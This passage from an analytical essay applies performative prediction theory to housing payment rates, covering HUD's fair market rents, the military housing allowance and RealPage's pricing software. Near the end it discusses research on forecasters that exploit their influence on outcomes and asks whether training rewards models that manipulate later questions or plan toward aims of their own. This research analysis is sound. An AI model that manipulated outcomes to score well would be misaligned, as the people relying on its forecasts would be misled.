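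The filter also creates a small loop. Housing agencies must offer public housing tenants a flat rent of at least 80 per cent of HUD's rate, as an alternative to a rent based on income. A higher rate can therefore raise some public housing rents, and so raise the cut-off. The filter then removes more cheap homes from the data, which raises the 40th percentile of the remaining rents. The effect is probably tiny, since most public housing tenants pay a rent based on their income, but it could occur even if no private landlord changed a price.

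Counting voucher homes should make little difference to HUD's rates across a whole city. Vouchers covered about 2 per cent of homes in the average neighbourhood in 2004, and the true pass-through probably lies between 15 and 41 cents on the dollar. If other rents don't respond, the loop gain, k, is below 0.01 for a rate based on average rent. Even if voucher homes were five times as common around the 40th percentile, k would be about 0.04. It could be larger in a ZIP code that has many voucher holders and its own rate.

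In fiscal 2023 HUD also began to use data from private companies, and it expanded the data's role the following year. For the fiscal 2027 rates, HUD used data from Apartment List, CoStar, Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), Moody's, RealPage and Zillow. It averages their figures for annual rent growth, then combines the average with the consumer price index. The private data now has a weight of about 55 per cent, down from about 65 per cent in the fiscal 2026 rates.

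HUD wants both kinds of data partly because the private sources pick up changes in new tenants' rents sooner. A Bureau of Labor Statistics study cited by CNA found that measures of these rents run about a year ahead of the official rent index. The official index is better at separating rent increases from changes in the mix of homes, because it follows a representative sample of the same homes over time and adjusts for their ageing. However, it can't separate increases caused by the payment from other increases.

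A local response by landlords affects the private-data part of the calculation only where there are enough local data, which HUD defines as at least three of the six sources. For fiscal 2026, 686 of HUD's 2,622 areas met this requirement, and they contained about 86 per cent of the population. Everywhere else HUD used a regional average, which a rent increase in one small town would barely change.

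The private data extend the latest census figures by only one year, and the next census figures replace that estimate. A temporary error in one company's index should therefore disappear from the following year's starting point, but a real increase in rents would remain because tenants would report it to the census.

Housing agencies can also pay for a local rent survey and ask HUD to reconsider a rate. HUD says they typically do so to make sure they can set adequate payment ceilings, so rates that are too low are more likely to be reviewed than rates that are too high. The fiscal 2027 rates use local surveys in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and all of Montana, among other places. The surveys have to be statistically representative, but even accurate surveys would leave the remaining errors skewed upwards if they corrected only the rates that were too low.

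HUD's growth estimates also help set some rents directly. In a notice, HUD (2025) uses the same method, with up to six private sources, to adjust the rents owners receive under certain assistance contracts. The adjustment is part of the contract, so the landlord doesn't have to look up the index or guess what tenants can pay.

### Why leaving recipients out may not be enough

Britain's rent officers leave out tenants who receive housing benefit, which appears to be a simple way to break the loop. In the formula, s becomes zero and k equals q, the effect on other tenants' rents. In the version of the hypothetical town where other tenants pay 10 cents more, this would reduce k from 0.26 to 0.1.

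How well the exclusion works depends on why rents rise. If landlords charge more only to tenants whose payment covers the increase, q is close to zero and the exclusion works well. If recipients use the extra money to compete for scarce homes, other tenants pay more too, and the exclusion removes much less of the effect. It removes nothing where a landlord owns a block of identical flats and charges every tenant the same rent, because a neighbour's lease includes the same increase.

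Removing recipients from the data can also raise the measured rent by changing which homes remain. Suppose the data cover ten tenants without housing benefit who pay £600, £650 and so on up to £1,050, so the 30th percentile is £700. After the government raises the allowance, the tenants in the two cheapest homes move away and claimants move in at the same rents. Because the claimants are excluded, the data now cover eight homes, starting at £700, and the 30th percentile is £800.

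A real list is much longer, so the figure would rise by less, and it would fall if claimants moved into the most expensive homes. Still, an official who saw the higher figure might conclude that rents had risen when only the tenants had changed. Neither problem affects what claimants receive while the rates are frozen.

### Rents recommended by software

The loop would be harder to trace if landlords used software to decide how to respond to the payment. RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily recommendations on what to charge for available apartments, though they don't have to follow them. The software drew on confidential data from competing landlords. According to Fortune (2025), critics argued that this helped RealPage's clients charge the highest possible rent. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company, which denied breaking the law.

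Out of concern for military tenants, 15 Democratic senators led by Elizabeth Warren and Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in February 2025 to examine whether landlords were using RealPage to inflate rents. According to *As military housing costs soar, Democratic senators urge the Pentagon* (2025), a news story that survives as a copy on a blog, the lawsuit claimed RealPage had led to substantial rent increases near bases in San Diego, Houston, Spokane and parts of Florida. The story gives no figures for those increases, and rents rose in many cities without large bases over the same period.

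The story also quotes Renee Villaman, whose family lives on base at Camp Pendleton in California. She had noticed that rents on the base and in nearby Oceanside seemed to rise together and wondered why. The allowance could explain it. If landlords in Oceanside raise their rents, for whatever reason, the department's survey records the increase and the allowance goes up. A company that runs privatised housing on the base can then charge more.

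The federal case ended in a settlement. In explaining the proposed terms, the Department of Justice (2025) distinguished between using the software to recommend a price for a particular apartment and training the model behind it. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data for recommendations. It may still train its models on confidential data that are at least a year old, but not on data from active leases.

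MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May, but its summary called the approval preliminary. A later Department of Justice document treats the judgment as final. Some states are still pursuing their own claims and, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement has made those claims pointless.

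Renters sued separately. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a federal court had approved their settlement with RealPage and a number of landlords. It covers people who rented apartments in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, says the court has not decided who is right. So the payments don't establish that the software raised rents, or by how much.

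Rents that landlords set with such software can reach the government in several ways. The military survey draws on a commercial database and online listings. Tenants report their rents to the census, and HUD buys average rents from RealPage itself. If the software has raised a rent, all these sources will correctly record the higher amount, because the tenant pays it or the landlord asks for it.

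RealPage's own index has only a modest influence on HUD's rates. If it overstated a city's rent growth by three percentage points, HUD's estimate of growth would be about 0.3 points too high with all six private sources available, or roughly $4 on a rent of $1,500. With only three sources, the error would be about $8. Replacing RealPage's index with another company's would remove that error, but not any real increase in rents that the software had caused.

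Shared software also makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. If 60 landlords set their rents independently and typically miss the market price by $50 in either direction, most of the misses cancel out and the average is off by about $6. If all 60 follow the same software and it recommends $50 too much, the average is off by $50. The department's aim of sampling 30 to 75 homes of each type assumes that landlords' errors are closer to independent than shared.

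The federal settlement limits the use of confidential data, but the military allowance is public. The terms described by the Justice Department, Fortune and MLex don't mention payment rates, so they appear to let landlords' software use the allowance to recommend rents. There is no evidence that RealPage or any other company does this. If one did, landlords would no longer need to look up the new rates each January, and many asking rents could change within days.

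This could also affect the study Congress has ordered of AI-calculated allowances. The text of Section 624 on AGORA bars price-fixers from the study but doesn't restrict where an eligible organisation gets its data. An eligible contractor could train its model on rents that another company's software had recommended. If the department later paid the model's rates, and landlords' software used those rates to recommend new rents, each system would be learning from the other's output.

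## Where repeated recalculation settles

When a payment raises rents and those rents enter the data, the agency calculates each new rate from figures that the previous rate helped to produce. An early mistake may fade within a few years, settle at a higher level or keep growing. The outcome depends mainly on the loop gain, k.

### A model with one rate

Consider one type of home in one town, with a base rent of R0. Suppose that each dollar by which the payment rate, P, exceeds the base rent adds k dollars to the measured rent, M:

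M = R0 + k(P − R0)

The agency sets the next rate at the measured rent plus a fixed amount, b. This amount might be a deliberate addition or a persistent error, such as one from a sample that includes too many renovated homes every year. The model is only an illustration, since no real market responds this linearly.

The displacement is the distance between the payment rate and the base rent, P − R0. After each recalculation it equals k times the previous displacement, plus b. It stops changing when it reaches b / (1 − k), because k times that amount, plus b, gives the same amount again. If k is between 0 and 1, the rate therefore ends at:

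P* = R0 + b / (1 − k)

Suppose the base rent is $1,500 and b is $50. With a k of 0.15, the rate rises to $1,550, then $1,557.50, and settles near $1,559. With a k of 0.6, it rises to $1,550, then $1,580, then $1,598, and settles at $1,625. The table applies the same $50 error to other loop gains. The gains for real programmes are rough estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Loop gain | Where it might occur | Final displacement | Recalculations to get within $1 of it |
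|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | HUD's city-wide rates, on a high estimate | $52 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Domestic military allowance, if half the surveyed landlords capture 20 cents per dollar | $56 | 2 |
| 0.46 | Overseas military allowance, if members respond like voucher holders | $93 | 6 |
| 0.6 | Illustration | $125 | 10 |
| 0.9 | Illustration | $500 | 59 |

For most of these programmes, the loop would add little to the original error. It becomes serious only as k approaches 1, where small differences in k also have large effects. An agency could ignore uncertainty about whether k was 0.04 or 0.1, but not about whether it was 0.6 or 0.9.

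After the error is corrected, the rate returns to the base rent gradually. If the agency with a k of 0.6 fixed its sample after the rate had reached $1,625, the next three rates would be $1,575, $1,545 and $1,527. With annual recalculation, the rate would take ten years to get within a dollar of the base rent.

Random errors do less harm than standing ones because they partly cancel out. Suppose each year's sample is typically off by $80, as often too high as too low. With a k of 0.6, the typical displacement would be $100, or 1.25 times the sampling error, whereas a standing error would grow to 2.5 times its original size. An agency with a strong loop should therefore worry more about a small bias that recurs every year than about a noisy sample.

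Rents also rise for reasons unrelated to the payment. If the base rent rises by g dollars a year and landlords respond to the gap between the rate and the current base rent, the final displacement is (b − g) / (1 − k). With no uplift and rents growing by $30 a year, a rate without feedback would trail the base rent by $30. With k = 0.6, it would trail by $75, because the low payment holds down some of the rents that determine the next one. An uplift of $30 would close the gap in both cases.

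The share of housing costs that service members pay themselves acts as a negative b. With a k of 0.1, a $100 deduction would leave the rate $111 below the base rent if landlords cut rents as readily as they raise them. The pre-1998 allowance, which also subtracted a fixed sum from measured costs, settled in much the same way.

### An error that looks smaller than it is

To check a rate after it takes effect, an analyst would normally compare it with the rents that landlords are charging. But some of those rents have already moved towards the rate, so the analyst sees only part of the displacement:

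P − M = (1 − k)(P − R0)

In the town with a k of 0.6, the rate settles at $1,625 and the measured rent at $1,575. The rate looks $50 too high but is $125 above the base rent. The other $75 appears in leases as ordinary rent. With a k of 0.15, the analyst would also see a $50 error, but the rate would be only $59 above the base rent. Once the rate has settled, the visible error always equals b, so the analyst cannot use it to judge how strong the loop is.

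The check could miss even the $50, which would appear only in a sound sample. If b comes from a flawed sample and the analyst uses the same kind of sample, the analyst will find an average rent of $1,625, the same as the rate.

When k is 1 and b is zero, recalculation returns whatever rate is already in place. If the department calculated the allowance only from the rents of privatised military housing, which typically match the allowance, the data would show $1,500 if the allowance were $1,500 and $1,900 if it were $1,900. Adding a standing error of $50 would then raise the rate by $50 every year without limit. With a k above 1, the yearly increases would grow, from $50 to $60 to $72 if k were 1.2. In practice, a budget limit or tenants' incomes would eventually interrupt the climb, and the straight-line model would no longer apply.

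### The general theory

Economists worried about forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it wrong (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954, Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast could influence an outcome and still be right, but they did not show how to find such a forecast efficiently.

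Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, turned the problem into a theory of machine learning. They write θ (theta) for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts. In the one-rate town there is a single parameter, the payment rate. Their theory uses four main ideas:

- The **distribution map**, D(θ), gives the data that would arise if someone used the model with parameters θ. In the town, a rate of $1,500 leads to one set of rents and a rate of $1,600 to another.
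- The **sensitivity**, ε (epsilon), limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and Zrnic's team measure the movement by the smallest average change that would turn one set of data into the other. If a $100 increase in the rate adds $50 to two rents in every five, the average change is $20 and ε is 0.2.
- The **performative risk** is a model's average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that its own use produces. A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk of all.
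- A **performatively stable** model has the lowest average loss on the data it has produced, with those data held fixed. Retraining leaves it unchanged.

Their example of a biased coin shows the difference between stable and optimal models. Suppose a coin comes up heads 70 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each further point on the forecast adds a tenth of a point to the chance of heads. A forecast of 72.2 per cent is stable, because heads then come up 72.2 per cent of the time. But the optimal forecast under squared error is 75 per cent, even though the true chance would then be only 72.5 per cent. The higher forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. A housing agency might likewise reduce its error by drawing rents together around its rate, so low error may not be the right aim.

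In the straight-line model, the payment moves the average rent but not the spread of rents around it. If the agency minimises squared error and has no standing error, the stable rate and the optimal rate both equal the base rent, provided k is not 1.

### When retraining converges

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining leads to a single stable model from any starting point:

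ε < γ / β

Gamma (γ) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit. A larger γ means the data determine the model more precisely. Beta (β) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a parameter or a data point changes by one unit. Each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

For a home in the town with rent y, the squared error is (y − P)², and its slope as the rate changes is 2(P − y). A one-dollar change in either the rate or the rent changes the slope by 2, so β is 2. The slope rises by 2 for each extra dollar on the rate, so γ is also 2, and the condition becomes ε < 1. If a higher payment raises some rents and lowers none, ε equals k, and the theorem gives the same limit as the straight-line model.

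The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose a $100 increase in the rate leads recipients to move from cheap homes to expensive ones, so that rents fall by $120 in the cheaper half of homes and rise by $120 in the other half. The average rent doesn't change, so k is zero and a rate based on the average would settle at once. But ε is 1.2 because it includes changes in both directions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rate will settle.

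Retraining may converge slowly. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that as the shrinking factor εβ/γ approaches 1, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 − εβ/γ). Ten rounds would take under two weeks for a website that retrained its model every night, but a decade for a department that sets allowances each January, and the housing market would probably change before the department finished.

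### A stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. This suggests that a weakly sensitive market should produce stable models that are nearly optimal.

For rents, however, the limit may be too loose to help. If some rents differ from the rate by as much as $1,000, a one-dollar change in such a rent can change the squared error by about 2,000, so L is about 2,000. With an ε of 0.15, the theorem allows the stable and optimal rates to differ by up to $300, even though they are equal in the straight-line model.

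In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic constructed a case where retraining leads to the worst possible model. The data in their example are a single number, z, which equals ε times the model's parameter, θ. With β and γ both set to 1, the loss is:

loss = θ²/2 − θz

With ε at 0.6 and a starting parameter of 10, z is 6 and the loss is −10. The best parameter for those data is 6, with a loss of −18, so retraining appears to help. But once the new model is in use, z falls to 3.6 and the loss rises to −3.6, which is worse than the original −10. Retraining keeps moving the parameter towards zero, where the loss is also zero. Every other parameter would give a lower loss on the data it produces.

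This happens whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining does converge, as the original theorem says. The problem comes from the loss, which equals half the squared error minus z²/2. Ordinary training can ignore the z²/2 term because it treats the data as fixed, but when the model influences the data, the term lowers the loss as z gets larger. An agency that used plain squared error in the straight-line town would not have this problem, but the example shows that convergence alone is not a reason to trust a model.

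Miller and colleagues also found that in some markets the performative risk has a single lowest point no matter how strong the feedback is. The straight-line town is one of these markets. With a k of 1.2, repeated recalculation would move the rate further and further from the base rent, even though the base rent would still be the rate with the lowest error. An agency that knew how rents responded to the rate could set it to the base rent directly.

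### Medians, thresholds and rents that do not fall

The convergence theorem does not cover the military allowance, because the department starts from a median. The median minimises the average absolute error, a loss whose slope jumps as the rate passes each rent. The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly curved, and this loss is neither. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing.

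In a hypothetical market of nine homes, three landlords always charge exactly the payment rate. The other six homes rent for $850, $900, $950, $1,050, $1,100 and $1,150, whatever the rate is. Any rate from $900 to $1,100 is then the median of the nine rents, so a department that sets the rate at the median could settle anywhere in that range.

If the department started at $1,000 and added a fixed $20 each year, the rate would climb to $1,120 in six years and stop there, because the median could rise no higher than $1,100. Using the average rent's response of 33 cents per dollar in the straight-line formula would give a stopping point of $1,030. Real surveys cover more homes, and landlords are unlikely to copy the rate so exactly.

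Thresholds in the survey rules, such as the one that decides which ZIP codes count, can also create more than one stable rate. Suppose that when the allowance is below $1,500, the survey covers only inland ZIP codes and the median rent is $1,450. At $1,500 or more, enough members live by the sea for the survey to add a coastal ZIP code, and the median is $1,550. Recalculation would then leave an allowance of either $1,450 or $1,550 unchanged, in the same town and with no landlord changing a price.

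In the theory, such a jump makes the sensitivity unlimited, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. If the jump goes the other way, there may be no stable model. In one of the original paper's examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Perdomo later showed that forecasters do not need smoothness. If outcomes stay within fixed limits and each depends only on the forecast for that case, an efficient method can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average. But the method may have to choose between forecasts at random, and identical families could then receive different payments, which would be hard to justify. The forecasts may also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point lower than any forecast above 50 per cent, and one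 point higher than any other forecast. Mixing forecasts of 50 per cent and very slightly more is accurate on average but leaves the event as unpredictable as a coin toss, whereas forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would make the outcome almost certain.

Landlords may raise rents more readily than they lower them. Suppose k is 0.2 for increases and zero for cuts. A sampling error of $100 raises the rate from $1,500 to $1,600 and the measured rent to $1,520. The following year, a $100 error in the other direction lowers the rate to $1,420, but rents stay at $1,520. Random errors would then push rents up over time instead of cancelling out. General inflation might hide this effect or gradually undo it. No study covered here measures responses to both increases and cuts in the same market well enough to show how large the difference is.

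### Rents that take time to respond

The original theory assumes that the data adjust fully to each model before the next retraining. Most rents cannot adjust that quickly, because landlords have to wait for leases to end. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stateful" version of the theory, developed by Brown and colleagues, in which new data depend on both the current model and the previous data.

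In a simple form of this version, a fixed share of the market responds each year and the rest doesn't change. The table shows the town with k = 0.6 and a standing error of $50, first when all rents adjust within the year and then when only half do.

| Recalculation | All rents adjust | Half adjust each year |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,550 | $1,550 |
| Second | $1,580 | $1,565 |
| Third | $1,598 | $1,577 |
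| Final rate | $1,625 | $1,625 |
| Recalculations to get within $1 | 10 | 21 |

Memory slows the loop without changing where it ends, so early measurements can understate the final displacement. After the first $50 increase, the measured rent rises by only $15, which suggests a k of 0.3 and a final displacement of $71, when the true figures are 0.6 and $125. This matters in practice because Collinson and Ganong found that voucher rents kept rising for four years after HUD's 2005 correction. The military survey should have less memory because it covers vacant homes.

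Over time, the response may weaken as builders add homes. If k started at 0.6 and fell to 0.2, the rate would move towards $1,625 and later fall back to about $1,563. A stateful model that tracked only rents could fail to predict this fall because it would have no data on homes under construction. An agency would need to include the housing stock in the model's state.

According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, retraining still converges in the stateful version if the data are not too sensitive to the model or to their own past, but the limit on the distance between stable and optimal models loosens by a factor of 1 / (1 − ε). The survey also points out that a model suited to the market's final state may be wrong during the years it takes to get there. Those years may matter more than the final state to a family whose lease starts next month.

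### Several systems learning at once

A town may have a voucher programme, a military base and landlords who set rents with software. Each of these systems uses data that the others have influenced. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) arranges these influences in a table, or matrix, that shows how strongly each system affects itself and each of the others.

Suppose a voucher agency and the military set rates in the same market, and each extra dollar on either rate adds 30 cents to the rent that both measure. If each always sets its rate $50 above the measured rent, both rates settle $125 above the base rent. An agency that measured only its own effect would estimate k at 0.3 and expect its rate to settle $71 above the base rent.

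One agency's error can also distort the other's rate. If only the voucher agency has the $50 error, its rate ends $87.50 too high and the military's ends $37.50 too high, even though the military's survey is sound. Reviewing the military's method would not reveal the cause.

Whether such a network settles depends on the spectral radius of the matrix, the factor by which displacements across the network eventually multiply each round. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that retraining converges to a single stable set of models if the spectral radius is below 1. In the example it is 0.6. Two loops that would each settle alone may not settle together. If each agency's rate affected its own data by 60 cents per dollar and the other's by 50 cents, the spectral radius would be 1.1 and both rates could keep moving away from their stable values.

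They also allow for imperfect retraining. If each round misses the best fit by at most η (eta) and otherwise multiplies the distance to the stable models by α < 1, the system's long-run distance from those models is at most η / (1 − α). This bound is the general form of b / (1 − k).

Keeping track of who affects whom can show that a network's rates will settle when a cruder test cannot. Suppose three agencies form a ring, and each affects only the next one's data, by 60 cents per dollar. An earlier condition that combines all the influences into one number gives about 1.04, which is too high to guarantee that the rates settle. The spectral radius is 0.6, which is low enough to guarantee it. When the spectral radius is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove only that some systems accumulate steadily growing losses whatever learning method they use.

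Their model assumes all the systems retrain at the same time. But landlords' software may update daily while a government rate changes once a year, so the software's recommendations could settle between government calculations. Suppose a one-dollar increase in the rate directly raises recommended rents by 30 cents, and each program then adds 50 cents for every dollar increase in the others' rents. Recommended rents would settle 0.3 / (1 − 0.5), or 60 cents, higher. If the survey consisted entirely of these rents, the agency's k would be 0.6, even though no program responded to the rate itself by more than 30 cents. There is no evidence that rental software uses the military allowance in this way.

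Rents and loan terms raise similar problems. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) includes a model of two banks that learn their lending terms at the same time. Borrowers choose between the banks, so the data each bank collects depend on both banks' terms. Landlords competing for tenants are in a similar position.

A payment that pulls rents towards itself is self-fulfilling, and in the straight-line model the danger is a steady climb rather than wild swings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2025), a review by Fybish and Susnjak, contrasts self-fulfilling loops with self-negating ones, in which outcomes move away from the predictions, as traffic does when drivers avoid a road that an app predicts will be busy. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022), Piliouras and Yu showed that several models predicting the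 same outcome can become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. Their result is not a good guide to rents because the loop in their model is self-negating.

### Strong feedback

Simple algebra gives the stable point for a single rate, even when k is above 1. If k is 1.2 and the standing error is $50, the stable point is $1,250, although recalculation would never reach it from any other rate. The military system, however, has about 1,800 medians, and many of them could affect one another.

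Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when the shrinking factor is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They consider an efficient general method unlikely. The result holds even with squared error and straight-line responses, but it concerns the hardest cases, not the typical housing market.

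Hardt (2026), who also worked on the original theory, is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. Hardt divides the outcome into a part that the model influences and a "stable signal" that it does not. In the town, the measured rent is (1 − k)R0 + kP, and the stable signal is (1 − k)R0, which is $600 when k is 0.6. Hardt proves that retraining can recover the pattern of a positive stable signal, however strong the feedback is, if the objective penalizes large predictions heavily enough.

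A website can rank videos from the pattern alone, but a tenant needs the right dollar amount. A modest penalty of 0.2 in Hardt's formula would settle the town's rate at $1,000 instead of $1,500. If k were the same everywhere, a town with twice the base rent would still get twice the rate, and an agency that knew k could convert the $1,000 back. Pulling the rate towards an outside estimate of rents would make more sense than pulling it towards zero. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a heavy penalty can remove the meaningful stable points.

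Where the loop gain k varies between towns, even the differences between their rates can be wrong. Two towns with a base rent of $1,500 and the same $50 error would end up with rates of $1,556 and $1,625 if their loop gains were 0.1 and 0.6. Service members of the same rank would receive $69 a month more in the second town, although the underlying markets were identical.

### How much of the theory has been tested

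Researchers have proved far more about performative prediction than they have observed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To build one, someone would have to use many different models on real people and record how the data changed each time, which could be slow, expensive or unethical. Most experiments instead take a real dataset and add an invented response to the model. The original paper's simulation, for example, combined real credit records with a formula for how loan applicants would react.

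Housing research comes closer to providing a real distribution map. Collinson and Ganong's study of the 2005 correction gives a partial one for one programme, but it covers the rents that recipients paid, not the data HUD used to set its next rates. Nobody has published even a partial map for the military allowance.

Recent work has relaxed some of the mathematical assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) links stability to "no-regret" learning, in which a model is updated continually and its total error is little worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers prediction ranges, such as one meant to contain nine rents out of ten. The feedback strength that governs convergence also affects whether those ranges can be valid. An agency facing strong feedback may therefore be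 unable to rely on its margins of error either.

The assumption that the same model always produces the same data fits housing least well. A rate of $1,600 would have different effects before and after a factory opened or a base expanded. Hardt allows the market to change over time and shows that the influence of the starting rate still fades if the feedback stays weak enough. But the rate then follows a changing market and may never settle at a single figure.

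Hardt shows that in an unchanging market, three successive models are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback. The town's rates of $1,550, $1,580 and $1,598 rose by $30 and then by $18, and 18 / 30 gives the correct k of 0.6. An analyst could then calculate that the rate was heading for $1,625, but not that the base rent was $1,500, because a town with a base rent of $1,625 and no standing error would produce the same three figures if it also started at $1,550.

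## What the model should be asked to predict

An agency can observe the same payment rates and rents in two towns even though the base rent is $1,500 in one and $1,625 in the other. A model trained to match the rents in leases will recommend the same payment in both. Whether that is the right recommendation depends on what the payment is for, and an agency could reasonably choose any of four targets.

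| Target | What the agency needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rents charged after the new rate takes effect | Leases or listings | Treats the payment's own effect as market rent |
| The rent that would have prevailed had the rate not changed | An estimate of how rents respond to the rate | No lease records it |
| Rents in a sample the rate can't reach | A similar market with few recipients | The two markets may grow apart |
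| The share of recipients who can rent an adequate home at a stated public cost | A definition of "adequate", a budget, and records of who found a home | Officials have to make openly political choices |

Most programmes use something close to the first target, and the data for it already exist. There is also a good argument for it, because a service member who arrives in a town where landlords ask $1,575 has to pay $1,575, even if the allowance added $75 to the rent.

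### A lower error from a worse rate

In the straight-line town with no standing error, matching observed rents does no harm, because the stable rate and the optimal rate both equal the base rent. That result assumes the payment moves the average rent without changing the spread of rents around it. If landlords copied a published rate, their rents would bunch together, and the spread would change too.

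Suppose the base rent is $1,500 and the loop gain, k, is 0.6. Rents have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 10,000, so a typical home rents for about $100 more or less than the average. Each extra dollar on the rate reduces the variance by 16. If the rate is x dollars above the base rent, the average rent is 0.6x above it, and the rate misses the average by 0.4x. The expected squared error is then:

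error = (0.4x)² + 10,000 − 16x

| Payment rate | Average rent | Squared miss of the average | Variance of rents | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $1,525 | $1,515 | 100 | 9,600 | 9,700 |
| $1,550 | $1,530 | 400 | 9,200 | 9,600 |
| $1,575 | $1,545 | 900 | 8,800 | 9,700 |
| $1,600 | $1,560 | 1,600 | 8,400 | 10,000 |

The model's error is lowest at a rate of $1,550, which is $50 above the base rent and $20 above the average rent landlords charge at that rate. The error is lower there because the market has become easier to predict. The typical error falls only from $100 to $98, but paying the extra $50 a month to 1,000 recipients would cost the agency another $600,000 a year. A rate of $1,600 gives the same error as a rate set at the base rent.

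If the variance of rents falls by v for each dollar added to the rate, the model's error is lowest when the rate is v / (2(1 − k)²) dollars above the base rent. With a k of 0.1 and a v of 16, that would be about $10. A stronger loop increases this gap because rents rise more with the rate, so overshooting reduces the model's accuracy less. If a higher rate spread rents out instead, the error would be lowest at a rate below the base rent. The value of 16 is invented, and nobody has shown that ordinary rents bunch around the military allowance.

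A better optimiser would only find the $1,550 more reliably. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method, in which an analyst first estimates how the data respond to a model and then picks the model with the lowest error on the data it would produce. Their theory covers models that shift both the average and the spread of the data. In this town the method would work as intended and recommend overpaying by $50. But the agency would by then have learned how rents respond to the rate, and it could use that knowledge to work out the base rent.

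Few agencies could find the lowest error by calculation anyway. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an analyst can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, the analyst has to compare it with every alternative, using the data each one would produce. For a housing allowance, that could mean paying many different rates to see how landlords respond. An agency is more likely to drift towards $1,550 by trial and error.

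### Does yearly refitting avoid the problem?

Someone defending the present approach could reply that agencies fit the model to the latest rents each year, treating those rents as fixed, rather than searching for the rate with the lowest error in this sense. This method doesn't favor rates that produce a narrower spread. In the bunching example, refitting would move a rate of $1,550 to $1,530, then to $1,518, and eventually back to $1,500.

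Research on forecasting supports this reply. Forecasters are often scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports what they really believe. This guarantee depends on the forecast not affecting the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy's explicit statement of that assumption in 1956.

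*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a forecast can affect the outcome, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate once made, unless it rules out some outcome completely. In the paper's simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These results apply to a forecaster that understands how its forecasts change events and takes advantage of this. A forecaster that treats the outcome as fixed and repeatedly updates its forecast will, under suitable conditions, settle on an accurate one.

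Changing the scoring rule is a less promising solution. For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules penalize an error at some probabilities vastly more than the same error at others, and with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve the same closeness. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler class of rules that discourages manipulation, but these also cover only two outcomes, and a rent can take hundreds of values.

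Refitting gives the model no incentive to pick a convenient stable point, but also none to pick a good one. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers react to the forecast, and it is accurate at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. If the newspaper kept updating the forecast to match the resulting risk, a first forecast slightly below 60 per cent would fall to 10, and one slightly above would rise to 90. A standard scoring rule gives those two final forecasts the same expected score, although a run is far more likely under the second. The same problem arises in a housing market with several stable rates, where the starting rate may determine which one refitting reaches.

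Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a series of blog posts, considers why ordinary training tends not to reward manipulation. Suppose a model could make the second of two questions easier by giving a slightly wrong answer to the first. Training would penalise the wrong answer, but the credit for the second answer would go to whatever parts of the model answered well, including parts that had done nothing to make the question easier. Because training penalises the manipulation in full and rewards it only in part, the behaviour tends to disappear. Demski doesn't consider this a guarantee, because training might still produce a model that plans towards aims of its own, though this is unlikely for a rent formula with a few adjustable weights.

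### Selection without planning

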